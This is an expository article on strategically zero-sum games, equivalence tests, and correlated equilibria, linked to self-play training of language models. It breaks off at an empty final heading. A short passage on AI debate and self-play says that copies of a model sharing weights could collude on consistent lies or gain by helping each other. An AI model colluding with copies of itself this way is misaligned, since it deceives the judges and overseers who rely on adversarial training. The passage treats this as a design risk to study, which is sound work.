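# Strategically zero-sum games and the division of games into common-interest and competitive parts

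## Why might the sum of rewards mislead about whether players' interests conflict?

In a strategically zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, but each player has the same incentives as in a game where they do. Moulin and Vial (1978) proposed this class in *Strategically zero-sum games*. Later theorists, including Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, worked out how to divide any game into a part where the players' interests agree, a part where they conflict, and a remainder that affects nobody's choices. Both lines of theory are relevant to AI engineers, who often train a model against copies of itself and want to tell from the rewards whether the copies are really opponents.

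### Payoff tables, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, each player has their own view of which outcomes are good and acts on it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2008) point out in *Games in Normal Form* that this view may include good things happening to someone else. A player's payoff already includes everything that player cares about.

In its simplest form a two-player game is a table. One player picks a row and the other, at the same moment, picks a column. A matrix A holds the row player's payoff for every combination and a matrix B holds the column player's, so that A_ij and B_ij are what the two get from row i and column j. The pair (A, B) is the payoff table. In matching pennies, for instance, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match and the column player wins if they differ (the row player's payoff comes first in each cell):

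| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy gives a probability to each action; write p for the row player's list of probabilities and q for the column player's. To get the row player's expected payoff, multiply every entry of A by the chance that play lands on it, and add up the results:

p'Aq = Σ p_i A_ij q_j

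The column player's expected payoff is p'Bq, where the prime means that p is written as a row so that the matrix multiplication works.

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. Suppose the column player shows Heads 70% of the time. Heads then earns the row player 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average and Tails earns −0.4, so Heads is the best response. But if the row player always shows Heads, the column player does better by showing Tails, which makes Tails the row player's best response, and so on. This cycle stops only when both players show each side half the time, because Heads and Tails then earn each player the same on average. Two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, provided the players may randomise.

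Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that B = −A and one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a constant-sum game, the entries of A + B all equal some number c. Adding a fixed number to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change any choice, so theorists mostly treat zero-sum and constant-sum games as one kind. The common-interest game, where A = B, is the opposite extreme. In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example, two drivers head towards each other in a country without traffic rules, and both do well if they pick the same side of the road and badly if they don't. Most games fall somewhere between these extremes.

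All of this applies to two-player games. With three or more players, a zero sum is not a sign of conflict, because any game becomes zero-sum if we add a dummy player who does nothing and whose payoff cancels the total of everyone else's.

### Self-play and the usual check

In self-play training, one model plays both seats of a game, and each seat earns its own reward. TD-Gammon, AlphaGo and OpenAI Five all learned this way. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models, using tic-tac-toe, a miniature poker game and a simple negotiation game. A system prompt tells the model which seat it occupies. When the game ends, one seat receives 1, 0 or −1 and the other receives the negative of that. The training update then makes each response more or less likely according to the reward of the seat that produced it. *GameSmith* (2026) extends the three games to 336 verified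 variants, using a language model to write the new ones. Because the same model plays both seats, people who design such training ask whether the copies could gain by helping each other.

This worry goes back to early work on AI debate, where two systems argue before a human judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) noted that the same weights can play both debaters. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, but the game would then no longer be zero-sum, and the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, likewise say that debaters gain incentives to collaborate when rewards are not zero-sum. Under zero-sum rewards, any shift in the judge's belief helps one debater and hurts the other, or matters to neither.

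The usual quick check for whether players' interests conflict is to add the two rewards at every outcome and see whether the total is constant. If it is, no joint plan can raise the players' combined reward. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model trained against itself on a zero-sum version of Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game. The two players' average score was zero at every stage by construction, so the researchers had to track how often the players reached a valid agreement instead, and that rate rose. The rise could be mistaken for growing cooperation, but the pair had no extra reward to win.

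The sum of rewards is harder to interpret when it varies, as it often does in real training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender with a zero-sum core reward. Both players also earn a reward for correct formatting, and the attacker earns another for revising prompts faithfully. The sum therefore varies with formatting and faithful revision, which have little to do with who wins.

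In another common design, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. *CompassPlay* (2026) says that the two may share weights and that the proposer's reward is often 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The solver's average reward is s, so the total is exactly 1. But the formula applies only to tasks that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Some designers also weight the proposer's reward by a judge's score, which makes the total depend on the task.

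### How the sum can change while incentives stay the same

The trouble with the check is that a player's choice depends on differences between the payoffs of that player's own actions, and the sum depends on a good deal more. Take matching pennies and pay the row player an extra 10 whenever the column player shows Heads:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 11, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | 9, 1 | 1, −1 |

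The total is now 10 in the left column and 0 in the right, so the game fails the check. But if the column player shows Heads, the row player gets 11 from Heads and 9 from Tails, a difference of 2. The difference was also 2 in the original game, where the payoffs were 1 and −1. The right-hand column and the column player's payoffs are unchanged. Each player therefore has the same incentives as before, and showing each side half the time is still the equilibrium.

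Let c be a list with one bonus for each column. With the bonuses included, the row player's expected payoff becomes p'Aq + c'q, because the probabilities in p add up to one. The second term can raise the row player's payoff, but it does not contain p, so it does not change which p is best. Candogan and colleagues use "nonstrategic" for the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. In their example, a couple choose between two evenings out, and one partner gets an extra point whenever the other picks the first option. The extra point changes the payoffs at the equilibria but not the equilibria themselves.

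Rescaling has a similar effect. If the payoffs are in dollars, as in an illustration by Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, multiplying one player's payoffs by 5 changes the sum but not that player's best responses. Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that multiplying one player's payoffs by 1,000 can change which outcome has the highest total. They compare the payoffs to amounts of money in two currencies with an unknown exchange rate. Having 10 units of one and 3 of the other is clearly better than having 9 and 3, but adding the two amounts is meaningless. Tewolde also proves that, among changes that act on each payoff separately, only rescaling by a positive number and adding nonstrategic terms preserve the equilibria of every game.

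Designers sometimes use a term of this sort on purpose. In Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, each debater receives a penalty for the distance between their own answer and the judge's final belief, and a bonus equal to the opponent's distance, which makes the game zero-sum. If the judge ends at 0.7 and the opponent answered 0.4, the bonus is 0.3 whatever the debater's own answer was, so it is nonstrategic when the judge's belief is held fixed. But arguments move the judge's belief, so the bonus gives a debater choosing what to argue a reason to push that belief away from the opponent's answer as well as towards their own. Whether a term is nonstrategic, and therefore harmless, depends on what counts as a player's action.

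The sum also has some merit, because the extra 10 in the altered pennies game is real reward. At equilibrium the two players' rewards total 5 on average, but they would total 10 if the column player always showed Heads. A column player who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to do this, but two players who pooled their winnings would have one.

The point about currencies is also weaker in self-play, because both rewards act on the same weights. Liu and colleagues' method subtracts a running average of each seat's reward in the update, which removes a constant offset but not differences in scale. If one seat's rewards were three times as large, its turns would contribute three times as much to the update of the shared weights. The payoff table alone therefore doesn't determine whether copies of a model are more like two separate players or like a pair who pool their rewards.

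### Three games with a varying sum

Matching pennies with the second player's payoffs tripled, so that B = −3A, is the plainest case of rescaling:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −3 | −1, 3 |
| **Tails** | −1, 3 | 1, −3 |

The total is −2 when the coins match and 2 when they differ.

The donation game is a standard model of altruism. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* introduces it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Donating costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1 the table is:

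| | Donate | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Donate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Keep** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not donating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither donates than if both do. The total is 4 if both donate, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does.

The last game is rock-paper-scissors in which both players receive a bonus e for a draw:

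| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | e, e | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | e, e | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | e, e |

This game is a special case of the one in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016), where each player has a separate payoff for ties, between −1 and 1. The general game is zero-sum only if the two tie payoffs add up to 0. In the special case, the players' payoffs add up to 2e after a tie and 0 otherwise.

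The total reward varies by 4 in both the tripled pennies and the donation game, so by that measure they are equally far from constant-sum. Yet both players do better when both donate than when both keep, while no change of outcome in the tripled pennies helps both players at once. In rock-paper-scissors with e = 0.05, the total varies by only 0.1, which makes the game look very nearly zero-sum, but the variation comes from a bonus that both players get at the same time. We therefore can't tell from the sum alone which differences would change what a player chooses and which are nonstrategic terms or differences of scale. Nor can we tell whether those terms and differences of scale matter to each seat separately or only to a pair that values its combined reward, or how large a difference must be before two copies trained against each other would have something worth gaining together.

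## When does a game that is not zero-sum have the incentives of one that is?

Moulin and Vial call two games strategically equivalent if, against each mixed strategy the opponent might use, each player ranks their own mixed strategies in the same order in both games. A game is strategically zero-sum if it is strategically equivalent to some zero-sum game.

Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, write the condition out. Suppose two games have the payoff tables (A, B) and (Â, B̂), with the same rows and columns. For any two strategies p and r of the row player, and any strategy q of the column player,

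p'Aq ≥ r'Aq exactly when p'Âq ≥ r'Âq

The column player's payoffs, B and B̂, have to meet the matching condition.

### The equivalence theorem

There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so nobody can check this condition pair by pair. Moulin and Vial proved a theorem that turns it into algebra. Two games are equivalent exactly when there are positive numbers a and b, and lists of numbers u and v, such that

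Â = aA + 1u'

B̂ = bB + v1'

Here 1 is a column of ones. The first formula multiplies the row player's payoffs by a and then adds u_j to every entry in column j. The second multiplies the column player's payoffs by b and then adds v_i to every entry in row i. Game theorists call this combination of a rescaling and a nonstrategic term a positive affine transformation.

One half of the theorem is that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant or adding a nonstrategic term to them does not change how that player ranks their own strategies.

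The other half of the result, which Heyman and Gupta call surprising, is that only rescaling and adding a nonstrategic term preserve the rankings. The reason is easy to see with two rows and two columns. In matching pennies, the row player's advantage from choosing Heads is 2 against Heads and −2 against Tails, so the row player is indifferent when the column player chooses each half the time. In any game with the same rankings, the row player is indifferent at the same point, so the two advantages must again be equal and opposite, say 6 and −6. Rescaling and adding a nonstrategic term can produce any such pair.

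But this argument requires a point of indifference, and a player with a strictly dominant action has none. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 if the other cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. In the donation game, donating lowers the donor's payoff by 1 in both cases. Players always prefer a lower probability of cooperating in the first game and of donating in the second, so their rankings of mixed strategies are identical. But no rescaling turns losses of 2 and 1 into equal losses. The theorem as Heyman and Gupta state it therefore needs an exception for games with strictly dominant actions.

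This doesn't contradict Tewolde's result that only positive affine transformations preserve the equilibria of every game, because a transformation that preserves the equilibria of one game may not preserve those of others. Heyman and Gupta use the two formulas as their working definition of equivalence. By that definition, the dilemma and the donation game are not equivalent, and only one of them is strategically zero-sum.

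### The test

If (A, B) is strategically zero-sum, then some choice of a, b, u and v makes the transformed payoffs cancel:

(aA + 1u') + (bB + v1') = 0

Divide by a, write g for b/a, and move the lists to the other side. The result is

A + gB = 1s' + t1'

where s = −u/a and t = −v/a. Each entry on the right is s_j + t_i, a number that depends only on the column plus a number that depends only on the row.

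The converse also holds. If A + gB has this form for some positive g, we can subtract s_j from the row player's payoffs in each column j, then multiply the column player's payoffs by g and subtract t_i from the result in each row i. The new payoffs add up to zero in every cell. So a game is strategically zero-sum if and only if some positive g makes A + gB the sum of a row term and a column term. The number g works like an exchange rate for adding the two players' payoffs.

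The interaction part of a matrix is what remains after subtracting from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adding back the average of the whole matrix. It is zero everywhere exactly when the matrix is a row term plus a column term. A game therefore passes if the interaction part of A is −g times the interaction part of B for some positive g. If both interaction parts are zero, any positive g works. If only one is zero, no positive g works and the game fails.

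In a 2×2 table the interaction part comes down to a single number,

d = x11 − x12 − x21 + x22

The interaction part has d/4 in the top left and bottom right cells and −d/4 in the other two. The row player's d is how much the advantage of the top row over the bottom row grows when the column player moves from the right column to the left. The column player's d is defined the same way, with rows and columns exchanged. The test requires the two values of d to have opposite signs or both be zero. If the signs are opposite, one player has more reason to choose the first action when the opponent chooses it, while the second player has less reason to do so when the first player does, as in matching pennies.

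### Applying it to small games

In the tripled pennies, d is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the row player and −12 for the column player. The signs are opposite, so the game passes, and g is 4/12 = 1/3. Dividing the column player's payoffs by 3 gives back ordinary matching pennies. The version with a bonus of 10 for the row player also passes. The row player's d is still 11 + 1 − 9 + 1 = 4, because the bonus is added once and subtracted once.

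For the donation game, the row player's d is 2 + 1 − 3 + 0 = 0, and so is the column player's. Donating costs 1 and brings the other player 3, whatever the other player does, so neither player's incentive depends on the other's choice. The game passes for every g. With g = 1, the total is simply 2 for each player who donates. To get a zero-sum game, subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever the *other* player donates:

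| | Donate | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Donate** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Keep** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, donating moves one point from the donor to the recipient. Keeping is still better by exactly 1, but the surplus is gone. If both players donate, they now get 0 each, the same as if both keep, whereas the original game gave them 2 each. Moulin and Vial's test excludes that surplus by design, since no player can raise their own share of it by changing their own action. A game can therefore pass the test even when the players could gain together.

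The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fails the test because both players have d = 3 − 0 − 5 + 1 = −1, and two negative numbers cannot cancel when g is positive. Any symmetric 2×2 game, meaning one in which the two seats are interchangeable, also fails unless d is zero, because exchanging the seats leaves d unchanged and both players therefore have the same value. In larger symmetric games the interaction parts can cancel, but only with g = 1, because B is A with rows and columns exchanged and the two interaction parts are therefore equally large. For self-play in a symmetric game, allowing rescaling therefore doesn't change the result.

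Rock-paper-scissors with a bonus e to each player for a draw is symmetric, so the only weight that could work is g = 1, and the weighted total is then the plain sum of the two players' payoffs. Removing the row and column averages from this sum leaves 4e/3 on the diagonal of the table and −2e/3 everywhere else. A game passes the test only if every remaining entry is exactly zero, so this one fails for every e other than zero. At e = 0.05, it fails even though the remaining entries are only about 0.07 and −0.03, which are small compared with the stakes of 1.

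This reverses the impression from the raw totals, which made rock-paper-scissors with a small draw bonus look much closer to zero-sum than the tripled pennies or the donation game.

### A larger example, and how rare the class is

Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, disguise ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a rescaling and nonstrategic terms:

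| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −1, 9 | 6, 13 | 2, 5 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 8, 3 | −2, 7 |
| **Scissors** | −3, 14 | 10, 6 | 0, 10 |

The totals run from 0 to 19 with no visible pattern. To find g, pick any two rows and two columns where both players' values of d are nonzero. The top two rows and the outer two columns give −1 − 2 − 1 − 2 = −6 for the row player and 9 − 5 + 1 + 7 = 12 for the column player, so g must be 6/12 = 1/2. It's easier to avoid fractions and compute 2A + B:

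| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| **Scissors** | 8 | 26 | 10 |

Each row is the top row plus a constant, −6 for the second and 1 for the third, so the matrix is a row term plus a column term and the game passes. Doubling the row player's payoffs and subtracting 7, 25 and 9 from the three columns gives that player's payoffs in the equivalent zero-sum game:

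| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −9 | −13 | −5 |
| **Paper** | −5 | −9 | −13 |
| **Scissors** | −13 | −5 | −9 |

Add 9 to every entry and this is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 4.

When each player has two actions, the class is large. If every payoff in a 2×2 table is drawn independently from the same continuous range, the two values of d have opposite signs half the time. In a bigger table, a single g has to fit more values. An m×n matrix has (m − 1)(n − 1) independent interaction values, so a 3×3 game has four for each player. One of them fixes g and the other three must then match exactly, which has probability zero in a random table. Raising one payoff in the disguised game by 0.01 would make it fail, whereas the same change in the tripled pennies would only alter g slightly. An exact test is therefore likely to fail on any table larger than 2×2 whose payoffs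 are estimated from sampled play, even if the underlying game is strategically zero-sum.

### What equivalence preserves

Equivalent games have the same best responses and therefore the same equilibria. Several convenient properties of zero-sum games thus carry over to games equivalent to them, as Moulin and Vial noted in corollaries that Heyman and Gupta restate. The equilibria form a single convex set, so the players can move gradually from one equilibrium to any other without leaving the set. They are also interchangeable, so if each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is an equilibrium too. Fictitious play, a simple learning process in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, also converges, whereas in general games with more than two actions per player it may not. Moulin and Vial's main theorem is about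 whether coordinated play can improve on an equilibrium.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give a player the same payoff, but adding nonstrategic terms, which a player's own choice doesn't affect, can make the payoffs differ. Suppose neither player's choice affects their own payoff, and the row player gets 10 if the column player goes left and 0 otherwise. Every pair of strategies is then an equilibrium, so the row player's payoff differs between equilibria.

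Adding nonstrategic terms can also change a player's maximin strategy, which maximises their payoff in the worst case. In a zero-sum game, the maximin strategies are exactly the equilibrium strategies. In the pennies game, the bonus of 10 leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but the row player's equilibrium strategy of showing each side half the time is no longer maximin. It guarantees only 0 on average, while always showing Tails guarantees 1. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) characterises when adding nonstrategic terms can make maximin play match or beat equilibrium play. Its definition of equivalence leaves out rescaling.

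### Neighbouring classes

Several older and newer classes of games lie inside Moulin and Vial's. They differ in which changes to a zero-sum game they allow. In the table below, k is any positive number:

| Class | Column player's payoffs |
|---|---|
| Zero-sum | −A |
| Constant-sum | −A + constant |
| Strictly competitive | −kA + constant |
| Row-constant | −A + row term |
| Zero-sum equivalent | −A + row term + column term |
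| Strategically zero-sum | −kA + row term + column term |

Isaacson and Millham studied row-constant games around 1980. In these games, the players' total payoff may vary between rows but not within a row, so replacing the column player's payoffs with −A, the negative of the row player's, leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged. The pennies game with a bonus has constant column totals, so it becomes row-constant if the players swap roles. The donation game has neither constant row totals nor constant column totals. Zero-sum equivalence, from *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016), allows nonstrategic terms in both players' payoffs, meaning terms that depend only on the other player's choice, but it doesn't allow rescaling.

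A game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players change their joint play, either both payoffs stay the same or one goes up and the other goes down. This definition depends only on the direction of the changes, not their size. Robert Aumann nevertheless wrote in a 1987 survey that such a game is always zero-sum for "an appropriate choice of utility functions", but he didn't define "appropriate" or give a proof. Textbooks repeated the claim. Moulin and Vial had already relied on an earlier statement of it by Aumann to include strictly competitive games in their class of strategically zero-sum games.

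In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou finally proved that in a strictly competitive game, the column player's payoff is −k times the row player's plus a constant, for some positive k. One of their two proofs uses only elementary steps. It compares the row player's payoff with the column player's *loss*. Strict competition makes the two rise and fall together, so they reach their highest values in the same cells and their lowest values in the same cells. Both can therefore be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the same cells at each end. If they still differed somewhere, some cell would have the largest gap between them. By shifting probability from a cell where both equal 0 to a cell where both equal 1, the players could make the row player's average payoff equal its value in the cell with the largest gap. Strict competition would then force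 the average loss to equal its value in that cell too, so the average gap would equal the largest gap. But this mixture puts some weight on a cell where the gap is zero, so its average gap must be smaller than the largest. This contradiction shows that the rescaled payoff and loss are equal in every cell, and undoing the rescaling gives the stated relation between the players' payoffs.

Their other proof is algebraic. It treats the change in each player's payoff as a polynomial in the players' probabilities, and shows that if two such polynomials always have the same sign, one is a positive multiple of the other.

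It matters here that the condition covers mixed strategies. Some authors apply it only to single cells of the table, which admits many more games:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, −9 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |

The players rank the four cells in opposite orders. But if the row player picks Top and the column player tosses a coin, their average payoffs are 1.5 and −4.5, and both prefer the Bottom-Right cell, which pays 2 and −2. So the game isn't strictly competitive once players can randomise. It is still strategically zero-sum, because the values of d are 4 and −10.

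Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace the claim to a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa and extend the theorem to games with infinitely many actions. They assume only that players can mix strategies and that payoffs are linear in each player's mixing. They leave the precise connection to Moulin and Vial's class for later work.

The class of strategically zero-sum games is much wider than the class of strictly competitive games. In the donation game, for example, both players gain if both switch from keeping to donating, so the game is far from strictly competitive, but it still satisfies Moulin and Vial's condition for being strategically zero-sum.

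Unilaterally competitive games, which Kats and Thisse defined in 1992, do not fit into this nesting. In these games, a player who changes strategy alone gains exactly when the other loses. Heyman and Gupta left the relation between these games and strategically zero-sum games for future research. Two of the examples above show that neither class contains the other. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is unilaterally competitive, since defecting always helps the defector and hurts the other player, but it is not strategically zero-sum. The pennies game with a bonus is strategically zero-sum but not unilaterally competitive. If the row player shows Tails and the column player switches from Tails to Heads, the column player's payoff rises from −1 to 1 and the row player's from 1 to 9.

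A looser notion of equivalence, from an unpublished 1996 paper by Liu, requires only that each player's *best* responses be the same in both games, however the player ranks the other actions. Liu gave an example of two games with the same best responses and different rankings, which proves that this condition is weaker. Such a pair arises if a player's three actions are worth 3, 2 and 1 in one game and 3, 1 and 2 in another, whatever the opponent does. The first action is the best response in both games, but the player ranks the other two differently. Equilibria depend only on best responses, so Liu's condition preserves them. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has the same best responses as the donation game, and hence as a zero-sum game, even though it fails the affine test. An engineer who cares only about where equilibria lie might prefer the looser notion, but it lacks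 the simple formula and doesn't describe how a player who is still learning compares two inferior actions.

### The rank of the total

Computer scientists often sort games by the rank of A + B, which is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. A zero-sum game has rank 0, and a constant-sum game whose constant isn't zero has rank 1. Low rank can make an equilibrium easier to find. *Fast algorithms for rank-1 bimatrix games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find one in a rank-1 game in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a power of the size of the game. For rank 3 and above, finding an equilibrium is as hard as it is for two-player games in general. Heyman and Gupta listed rank 2 as unsettled in 2019.

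Rank is a poor guide to incentives, though. The disguised rock-paper-scissors game has rank 3, the highest possible for its size, and is strategically zero-sum. Consider a prisoner's dilemma that pays 1 each for cooperating, 0 each for defecting, 2 to a lone defector and −2 to a lone cooperator. The players' payoffs add up to 2 when both cooperate and 0 otherwise, so the game has rank 1. But both players have d = 1, so it is not strategically zero-sum.

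Rescaling and nonstrategic terms can change a game's rank without changing the game strategically, so Heyman and Gupta, in their paper on rank reduction, look for the equivalent game with the lowest rank. They search for the positive weight g that minimizes the rank of the weighted sum of the interaction parts of A and B. If the minimum is 0, the game is strategically zero-sum. If it is higher, the reduction may still make the game easier to solve. In one 6×6 example, g = 4 reduces the rank from 6 to 2, and g = 2 gives a different game that also has rank 2.

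### Recognising and solving these games

In *Exploiting Concavity in Bimatrix Games* (2010), Kontogiannis and Spirakis turned the search for an equilibrium into the optimisation of a quadratic function, which is easy if the function is convex, or bowl-shaped. They called the games for which this works mutually concave. Under that version of the definition, a game could lose the property if the two players' payoffs were rescaled by different factors, whereas a strategically zero-sum game always remains strategically zero-sum. In *On mutual concavity and strategically-zero-sum bimatrix games* (2012), they concluded that their characterisation and Moulin and Vial's pick out the same games. Moulin and Vial's characterisation implies a procedure for recognising these games, but they didn't study how long it takes. Kontogiannis and Spirakis worked out that the time grows as m³n³ for an m×n table.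 The time for their own method grows as m²n, where m is the smaller dimension.

Heyman and Gupta cut this to mn, the number of cells. Their method follows the steps of the rock-paper-scissors example. It computes g from one set of differences, forms the weighted total, checks that the total is a row term plus a column term, and subtracts those terms. For a 100×100 table, m³n³ is a trillion, m²n is a million and mn is ten thousand. In their experiments, a desktop computer processed tables with 10,000 rows and columns in 3.6 seconds on average. An exact method can't be much faster, because it has to read the whole table.

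Payoff tables without interaction are a separate case. In such a table, a player's payoff is just a row term plus a column term, as in the donation game, so one of that player's actions is best whatever the opponent does. If the opponent plays a best response to that action, the two actions form an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

In all other cases that pass, linear programming finishes the job. Write Â for the row player's payoffs in the equivalent zero-sum game. The row player looks for the probabilities p that make the guaranteed payoff w as large as possible, given that

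Σ p_i Â_ij ≥ w for every column j

with the probabilities nonnegative and adding up to one. Standard software solves such problems quickly even when they are large. A matching problem gives the column player's strategy, and the two strategies together are an equilibrium of the original game. The payoffs have to come from the original table, however. In the disguised rock-paper-scissors game both players choose each action a third of the time, which earns them 7/3 and 22/3 on average, whereas the row player's value in the equivalent zero-sum game is −9.

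More recent work is mostly about games that fail the test. Heyman (2019), in *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games*, recognises games equivalent to a rank-1 game by solving little more than one quadratic equation, then solves them with the fast rank-1 algorithms. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) reduces low-rank games to smaller equivalent games with constraints on the players' strategies, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a reduction to exist. It also gives three ways to compute the extremal equilibria, the corner points from which one can build all the others.

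## Can coordinated play improve on equilibrium in a strategically zero-sum game?

Players who choose independently can sometimes do better by following a common signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. A signal improves on an equilibrium if it raises one player's payoff without lowering the other's. Moulin and Vial studied completely mixed equilibria, in which each player gives every action positive probability. They proved that a game with such an equilibrium is strategically zero-sum exactly when no signal in a broad family improves on that equilibrium, apart from some degenerate cases discussed below.

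### Plans that players follow willingly

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the best-known kind of plan, the correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a probability distribution that both players know, then privately tells each player their own action and nothing else. Let μ_ij be the probability that the mediator draws row i and column j. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. For the row player this means that

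Σ_j μ_ij A_ij ≥ Σ_j μ_ij A_kj for every instruction i and every alternative k

and the column player's condition is the same with B and the roles exchanged. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two instructions are independent, so that hearing one reveals nothing about the other.

The game of Chicken shows how a plan can help. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

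| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver swerves with probability x, a driver's expected payoff is 6x + 2(1 − x) from swerving and 7x from going straight. These are equal at x = 2/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. They crash with probability 1/9.

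A mediator could pick one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tell each driver only their own move. Both drivers then average (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight averages 7/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and both do better than in the mixed equilibrium. The mediator can raise the average to 5.25 each by choosing the outcome where both swerve with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4. If both swerved any more often than that, a driver told to swerve would do better to go straight.

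Chicken is outside Moulin and Vial's class because d = 6 − 2 − 7 + 0 = −3 for both players, and the test requires opposite signs.

Moulin and Vial's own scheme asks less of a plan. Each player decides whether to accept it *before* hearing an instruction. A player who accepts has to obey. A player who refuses picks some action without learning what the instruction would have been, while the other player carries on with the plan. With q_j for the total probability of column j under the plan, the row player accepts if

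Σ_ij μ_ij A_ij ≥ Σ_j q_j A_kj for every row k

Game theorists now use the term "coarse correlated equilibrium" for a plan that both players accept. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) uses the concept to model people who hand their decisions to a platform or cartel that cannot punish anyone who opts out.

Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, since a player who would obey every instruction has no reason to refuse the plan beforehand. If each player has only two actions, the converse also holds. Refusing the plan in favor of a fixed action then changes what the player does only when the instruction would have been the other action, so a player who gains by refusing the plan would also gain by disobeying that instruction. The coarse scheme therefore adds nothing in Chicken, and it can add something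 only in games where some player has at least three actions.

### Why no plan beats the equilibrium

MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, gives a short proof for zero-sum games. A small change extends the proof to strategically zero-sum games, in which A + gB is a row term plus a column term for some positive g.

Take any coarse correlated equilibrium μ. Let p and q be its marginals, that is, the total probabilities it gives to each row and each column. Write A(μ) and B(μ) for the players' average payoffs under the plan. Neither player gains by leaving for a fixed action, so neither gains by leaving for a mixture of actions. In particular, the row player doesn't gain by leaving the plan and drawing independently from p, and the column player doesn't gain by drawing from q:

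A(μ) ≥ p'Aq

B(μ) ≥ p'Bq

Adding g times the second inequality to the first gives a new inequality. Its left side is the average of A + gB under the plan, and its right side is the average when the players draw independently from p and q. Each entry of A + gB is a number for the row plus a number for the column, so its average depends only on how often each row and each column comes up. These frequencies are the same under the plan and the independent draws, so the two sides are equal. Since g is positive, both of the original inequalities must be equalities.

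The row player's condition for accepting the plan now becomes p'Aq ≥ Σ_j q_j A_kj for every row k, so p is a best response to q. By the same argument, q is a best response to p. The marginals therefore form a Nash equilibrium that gives both players the same payoffs as the plan. If the game has only one equilibrium, no plan that both players would accept can give either of them a higher payoff than that equilibrium does.

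MacQueen also proves an approximate version. If neither player of a zero-sum game can gain more than ε by leaving the plan, then neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the marginals. With a weight g, the same steps give bounds of (1 + g)ε for the row player and (1 + 1/g)ε for the column player. In matching pennies with the second player's payoffs tripled, g = 1/3, so the bounds are 4ε/3 and 4ε.

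### Why a plan does help in other games

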